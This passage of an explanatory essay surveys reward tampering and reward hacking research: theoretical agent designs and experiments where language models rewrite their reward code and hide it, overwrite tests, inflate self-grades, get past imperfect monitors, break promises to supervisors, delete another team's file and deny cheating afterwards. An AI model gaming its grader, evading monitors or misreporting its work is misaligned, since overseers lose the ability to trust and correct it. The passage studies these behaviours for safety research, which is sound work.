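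A counterfactual agent does not need a hand-written model of feedback. The designers choose a safe policy that is unlikely to influence people. The agent predicts which reward function it would have ended up with under that policy, and maximises that function in the real world. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user changes the settings can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds whatever the actual settings are.

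This works if the agent can learn what leads people to make corrections, and if the same process applies in the imagined case as in the real one. The agent may also ignore good advice. If people notice a flaw in the reward function only because of what the agent actually did, the agent may disregard their correction because they wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

The counterfactual design does not fully answer Cohen's argument either. An agent following the safe policy would never hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera, so the rewards it would have received under that policy fit the distal and proximal models equally well. The agent therefore has no grounds for rejecting the proximal model, though it does not adopt it outright.

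Both designs give the agent a reason to seek more information about what people want. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and Hutter warn that the agent might forcibly interrogate its user. The incentive requires a horizon of at least two steps, because information gained now can improve only later actions. A myopic version would therefore have no reason to interrogate the user for information, but it would also have no reason to ask.

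Everitt and Hutter suggest combining the approaches, so that an agent learns what people intend but ignores future changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, people could replace the process with one that returned the present reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

### Falsifying the inputs

An agent that can't change its reward function can still feed it false inputs. Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving.

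In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study the extreme case, a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its own inputs however it likes. They compare agents that seek reward, a particular goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. A reward-seeking agent values only the reward its inputs signal, so it would use the box to maximize that signal, whatever was happening in the outside world. According to *delusion box*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Ring and Orseau argue that many other simple agents would use it too.

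A third version of the grid world models a weaker delusion box. The agent can see only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it saw when it last looked at the goal area. A special square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens, and the picture stays there as the agent moves. To get the most reward, the agent fills its view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. (A fifth picture would clear them all.)

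This strategy takes several steps, so a myopic agent starting far from the goal would have no reason to collect the pictures. But the diagram again contains a one-step path, from the action to how the camera shows the world, then to the next observation and the next reward. A myopic agent would therefore gain immediately if it could add a picture while looking at the goal area.

A short horizon also removes a reason not to tamper when the agent and the reward function share a camera. The fake pictures make it harder for the agent to see where it is going. A far-sighted agent has some reason to keep its view clear because its later decisions depend on it. A myopic agent places no value on those decisions, so it would give up a clear view for a slightly higher reward on the next step.

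### Rewarding histories or beliefs

The first of Everitt and Hutter's two remedies for input tampering is a reward function that reads the agent's entire history of actions and observations. In the third grid, it could reward the agent only for going up one square, moving right and then stopping. A suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. But knowing this is of little practical help, because designers who already knew the right sequence of actions could program it directly. They would need a function that can recognise success by many routes, including ones they have not thought of. Reading the full history also gives no protection against an agent that replaces the reward function, because the original function can no longer penalise the agent.

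The second remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), bases the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that holds a sheet of paper in front of Cohen's camera still believes that the box behind the sheet shows 0.6, so a reward based on that belief does not increase. Hibbard also proved that such an agent would not choose to rewrite its utility function to deceive itself, because it would judge the rewrite by its current function.

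The reward function must read the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that the world is in the first of two states. One internal model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched the agent from one format to the other, the same reward function would start encouraging the opposite behaviour.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges the related problem that designers describe what they want in terms of their own understanding of the world, but a complex agent learns its own model. Designers therefore need a procedure for finding the right things in a model they did not write. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the method needs an agent with an accurate model, but argues that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters first. For example, someone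 who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair reply to the worry about accuracy, but it's possible that nobody would know how to read an accurate model.

Belief-based rewards can work in the grid because the agent's view is clear at the start and it can remove the pictures later, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps it predict what it will see. If no possible observation revealed whether a task had succeeded, representing success would not help a model trained to predict observations.

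### What a trained system would need

Everitt and Hutter give pseudo-code for their agents, but in 2021 they left practical algorithms and experiments to later work. The table lists what designers would have to supply for each approach.

| Approach | What a real system would need |
|---|---|
| Present reward function | A planner that predicts future states, and a reward function it can apply to states it has only imagined |
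| Direct learning | A list of possible intentions with starting probabilities, and a correct model of how people give feedback, including corrupted feedback |
| Counterfactual reward function | A safe policy, and a causal model that can predict how people would have responded to it |
| History-based reward | A way to recognise success from a complete record of actions and observations |
| Belief-based reward | An internal model of the world that the reward function can read, in a format that stays stable or that designers can track |

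A language model trained with a policy gradient does not normally have these parts, and it does not consult a separate reward function before it answers. Developers could imitate the first approach by copying a coding agent's tests before it starts work and grading the result with that copy. This would defeat an agent that edits the working copy, but the saved copy would still be a file on some computer, and an agent that could reach it would gain by changing it. The planner in Everitt and Hutter's design would have no such incentive, even with full access. Everitt and Hutter expect that a sufficiently capable agent could get around most attempts to isolate or encrypt the reward process.

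Some existing algorithms resemble parts of these designs. Everitt and Hutter cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may ignore later changes, because it estimates an action's value assuming that the best actions will follow. Some variants of SARSA, a similar algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may instead plan around such changes. Everitt and Hutter also count decoupled approval among the methods for learning the right reward function, and its inventors trained working agents with it in REALab.

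The more recent system of Opryshko and colleagues uses the agent's current values to filter its experiences. It resembles the version of the first design that plans around later changes, and it may also resist correction, since an agent that valued rocks might reject the experience that would have taught it to value diamonds.

All of these designs specify what an agent is supposed to maximise. Everitt and Hutter set aside Turner's concern that training may produce a network with some other objective.

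## What language models do when their grade is within reach

Only experiments can show whether a trained network has come to pursue its reward, and researchers have run several on language models.

### From flattery to rewriting the reward

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that had learned minor forms of cheating would go on to tamper with its reward. They trained the model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the first, it could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete.

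The researchers then gave the model a version of its own training code and let it edit the part that set its reward. They never trained it on this last task, so nothing had reinforced tampering.

The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials. If its true rate had been one attempt in 30,000 trials, the chance of seeing none in 100,000 would have been only about 4 per cent.

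Echoing a user's views is reward gaming, while editing the reward code is reward tampering. The edit took one step if a step is a whole interaction, but if each command is a step, editing the code and then hiding the edit takes at least two.

An agent that always chose the action with the highest score would have tampered in nearly every trial. The low rate fits Turner's argument that training on reward does not normally produce an agent that wants reward. But Turner also relied on agents not trying to tamper, and this model tried to tamper without any practice.

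Adding standard harmlessness training did not significantly change how often the model tampered. Training it not to flatter reduced tampering substantially, though not to zero. The setting was artificial, since the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a hidden space to plan in. Anthropic drew no conclusions about how the leading models of 2024 would behave in realistic settings.

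### A model that sets its own reward

Africa and Ting made tampering much easier by using the grade a model gives itself as its reward. The model can always give itself a 1, so it always has a way to tamper, as their proof requires.

Africa and Ting compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score for the answer |
| Honest | Yes | External score for the answer |
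| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The honest and self-grade arrangements used the same instructions, so any extra inflation under self-grading comes from the grade's control over the reward.

The experiment used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts overlaps with a reference text, scored the summaries. Training used REINFORCE for 500 rounds.

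In each round, the model wrote both its answer and its grade, then received one reward. The hack therefore took one step. It was tampering in the narrow sense of wireheading, although the designers had deliberately given the model control of its reward.

On summaries, the self-grading Llama model soon earned a reward of about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control arrangement, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Under self-grading, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. In the honest arrangement, it was about 0.55 for summaries and close to zero or negative for the other two tasks.

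REINFORCE uses the same reward to strengthen both the answer and the grade, which explains why separating the grade from the reward helped. When the two are separate, the reward depends only on the answer. For any given answer, grades of 0.9 and 0.4 receive the same reward, so the average update favours neither. The same cancellation protects decoupled approval. When the grade is the reward, a grade of 0.9 receives 0.5 more than a grade of 0.4, so training makes the higher grade more likely.

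The inflation of 0.55 in the honest arrangement is therefore probably overconfidence that the model had before training, and Africa and Ting interpret it the same way. Part of it may come from ROUGE, which gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. A model can then rate its summary fairly and still appear to inflate its grade.

Mistral's arithmetic accuracy stayed at 0.75 while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and tampering as two additive sources of reward. But under self-grading, the reward for an answer depended only on the grade the model gave it, whether or not it was correct, so training may have left an existing skill intact.

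The experiment is strong evidence that myopic training reinforces one-step tampering when tampering is easy, but much weaker evidence about a model's goals. REINFORCE makes a model more likely to produce a high grade, as it would any other rewarded output, and the models did not have to find a hidden weakness or get past any protection.

### Overwriting the tests under an imperfect monitor

A model can also discover one-step tampering on its own. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. A loophole in the environment let an answer redefine the function that ran the tests, and so replace its own grader.

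The researchers did not prompt the model to use this loophole or train it on examples of it. Each training run produced about 100,000 answers, so an exploit that appeared at a constant rate of once in 10,000 answers would turn up about ten times. This is far more exploration than Turner's robot could survive. If a model can reach the software through its ordinary answers, the difficulty of finding an exploit therefore offers little protection.

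To discourage the hack, the researchers penalised the model for answers that a monitor flagged as suspicious. They calculated that, with a monitor that was 90 per cent accurate, hacking would earn 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

These figures follow from a penalty of 3 points, which cancels the reward for passing. A hack that the monitor catches keeps only the 0.5 for compiling, while one that it misses earns the full 3.5:

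0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

The model solved about 35 per cent of the problems when it tried honestly, and the monitor wrongly flagged a tenth of its attempts:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The same arithmetic gives a general condition. Let q be the monitor's accuracy, on hacks and honest attempts alike, and s the share of problems the model can solve. Hacking earns 3.5 − 3q on average, and honest work earns 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − q). Honest work therefore pays better when

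q > 1 − s/2

| Problems the model can solve | Accuracy the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | Above 95% |
| 35% | Above 82.5% |
| 80% | Above 60% |

As in the example of the button within reach, the discount factor does not appear. Whether the model hacks depends on how much reward it can get from honest work, so a monitor that is good enough for easy problems may fail on hard ones. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues also found that including easier problems in training reduced hacking with and without a monitor.

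The calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random. Wong and colleagues simulated such monitors by flipping some of the correct labels. They also tried two realistic monitors, a detector that read the model's internal activity and a larger language model acting as a judge. Most training runs against these realistic monitors still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors that were no more accurate did at least as well. A realistic monitor's mistakes follow patterns, and training can reinforce whatever gets past it, as happened with the tampering detector in REALab.

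Two other environments tested reward gaming. In one, a medical chatbot earned half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, a model earned points for including details in short biographies, even if it invented them. Either hack could be done in a single answer without changing the grader. The researchers used what they had learned from the programming task to design better monitors for these environments, and with some of them, hacking stayed as rare as it had been before training.

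### How a one-step hack can spread

Farquhar and colleagues expected single-step hacks to be easier to find and fix than multi-step ones. But learning such a hack may change how a model behaves elsewhere, as MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their trainers' aims. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training.

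Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested. During training, the developer adds an instruction that presents reward hacking as acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but the misbehaviour spreads much less.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The system prompt contained hints about possible hacks. One was to end the program before any test ran, which is tampering because it stops the grading process. Another was to recognise each test's input and return the expected output, which is gaming because the tests run as intended. The model in MONA's programming experiment sometimes did this too. Either hack fits into one program, so even myopic training can reinforce it.

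In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was hacking almost every time by the end of training. The researchers then tested it on ten equally weighted measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor. In another, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. In the last, the model worked for a trading firm that would expand the AI's role if one more human manager broke the rules, and it could frame someone.

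Models that had learned to hack scored clearly higher on these measures overall than models that had not. With inoculation prompting, they scored very similarly to models that never learned to hack. Patching the environment so that the hacks no longer worked also kept misalignment low and, unlike inoculation prompting, prevented the hacking itself.

A third remedy, used before reward training, also failed. The researchers trained some models on about 56,000 machine-written documents that described reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find flaws. These models then generated favourable descriptions of reward hacking, and arguments for that view in debates. But after learning to hack, they scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than hacking models that had not been trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36). Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened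 the link between hacking and misbehaviour that they were meant to break.

Inoculation prompting may not always work either. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in another replication with different models, and Højmark and colleagues note that the method can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

These experiments complicate the case for short horizons. A myopic agent would gain nothing from framing a colleague to win a larger role later, yet a model might do so after training that reinforced only one-step hacks. The evidence is indirect, because the trading scenario makes up only a tenth of the score. The models also had little choice but to hack, because a correct program would fail the faulty tests. The results therefore concern what happens after a model learns to hack and provide little evidence about how readily it would start.

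### Whether models follow the grader

A model can hack out of habit, without thinking about reward. For example, it might have learned to skip difficult tests. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured whether models act on what they believe their grader wants.

Højmark and colleagues used synthetic documents, as Jose and Stastny did, to change what a model believed its grader rewards. Telling the model this in its prompt would have been a poor test, because it might disbelieve the claim or recognise the experiment. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief, including invented news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

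The researchers began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. They trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The grader gap is

(share of comprehensions in the first copy) − (share of comprehensions in the second copy)

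If the first copy used comprehensions 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap would be 70 points, with a positive gap meaning that the model follows the grader. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. The users' preference must oppose the grader's because a model that learned only what the grader prefers might assume that users want the same thing and change its style to please them.

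To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method always identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already tended to favour the grader.

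They then measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack programming tasks by editing the test files. This hack was tampering within a single graded task, although opening and editing a file may take several commands. On the short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

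Choosing a style to please a grader is neither tampering nor gaming, but the result matters because the documents never mentioned the hack these models had learned. Training on one kind of tampering had made them more responsive to the grader in a choice unrelated to tests.

The researchers also studied four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

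| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Most of the change therefore came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which led the model to keep its promise and give up the task. This comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, an agent that prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Both sets of documents discussed honesty but only one had this effect, which is evidence against the explanation that the model already valued honesty and just needed a reminder.

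The model must make the promise before it can break it, so breaking it takes at least two actions. Some checkpoints also searched for and read the script that would grade them, in up to a third of runs on the tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Reading the script earns no reward by itself, so it is preparation for a multi-step hack if each command has its own reward, and part of a single step if one reward covers the whole task.

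### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues describe several weaknesses of their method. They had to revise the documents many times before the results became reliable, so a small gap in a new model could mean that it does not seek reward or that the documents did not work. Most of the tasks were short and simple. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model. Differences in how convincing the documents were could also favour one party, but this would not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints that read the same documents.

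Beliefs instilled through documents may also be shallow. Jose and Stastny's documents changed what models said about reward hacking, but did not have the intended effect on how later training changed the models. Shallow beliefs are less of a problem for the grader gap, which measures an immediate change in behaviour, but they would matter more if someone used the gap to predict how a model will develop.

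The measurement also doesn't show whether the model's goals extend beyond the current episode. A model that pleased its grader to protect a longer-term goal would have the same grader gap as one that only wanted reward on the episode. In the forum discussion *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined o3's reasoning recalls that people commonly took the short-horizon view, that the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and so less worrying. Distinguishing the two would require varying what the model expects training to do to it, a subject GLM-5.3 sometimes considers in its reasoning.

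A model's written reasoning is only a partial guide to whether it is seeking reward. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 per cent. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than a grader gap, since a model can know its work will be graded and still ignore the grader's preferences.

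### Cheating rates in current models

Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, includes a test of 20 models acting as agents on ordinary tasks. The test reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

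OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs, and the newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

These rates are much weaker evidence about tampering than the training experiments. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This was at least careless, but the agent did not tamper with its grade. A single overall rate does not show how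 many runs involved tampering with a scorer, or how many commands the cheating took.

These tests also took place after training, so the scores could not change the models. An agent that deletes somebody else's file may just be putting too much weight on finishing its task. Africa and Ting, by contrast, could trace the extra grade inflation to the grade's control over the reward.

A low rate is also ambiguous, because a model may recognise that it is being tested even though Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent developers from training on them. A reward-seeking model might then behave well because it expects the evaluators to approve. GPT-6.2 Astra's result suggests that it handles such tasks well, but does not show what it would do with write access to its own training signal.

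Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the opposing view that minor cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. The experiments on spreading misbehaviour give this view some support, because Denison's model moved from flattery to editing its reward. However, it did so in only one trial in 730, so a model that often cheats in ordinary ways may still rarely tamper with its reward.

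The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Its cybersecurity tests ask a model to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs per model: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Each rate has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way, so the three OpenAI models may not differ at all.

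AISI counts any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating, which covers much more than tampering. Agents have occasionally gone outside the systems they were permitted to use to get an answer, but doing so doesn't alter the grader.

Most of the models in AISI's tests would not admit wrongdoing when questioned afterwards. A myopic model might deny cheating to win immediate approval, while a far-sighted one might do so to avoid later correction. Researchers cannot tell from the cheating rates which motive a model had.
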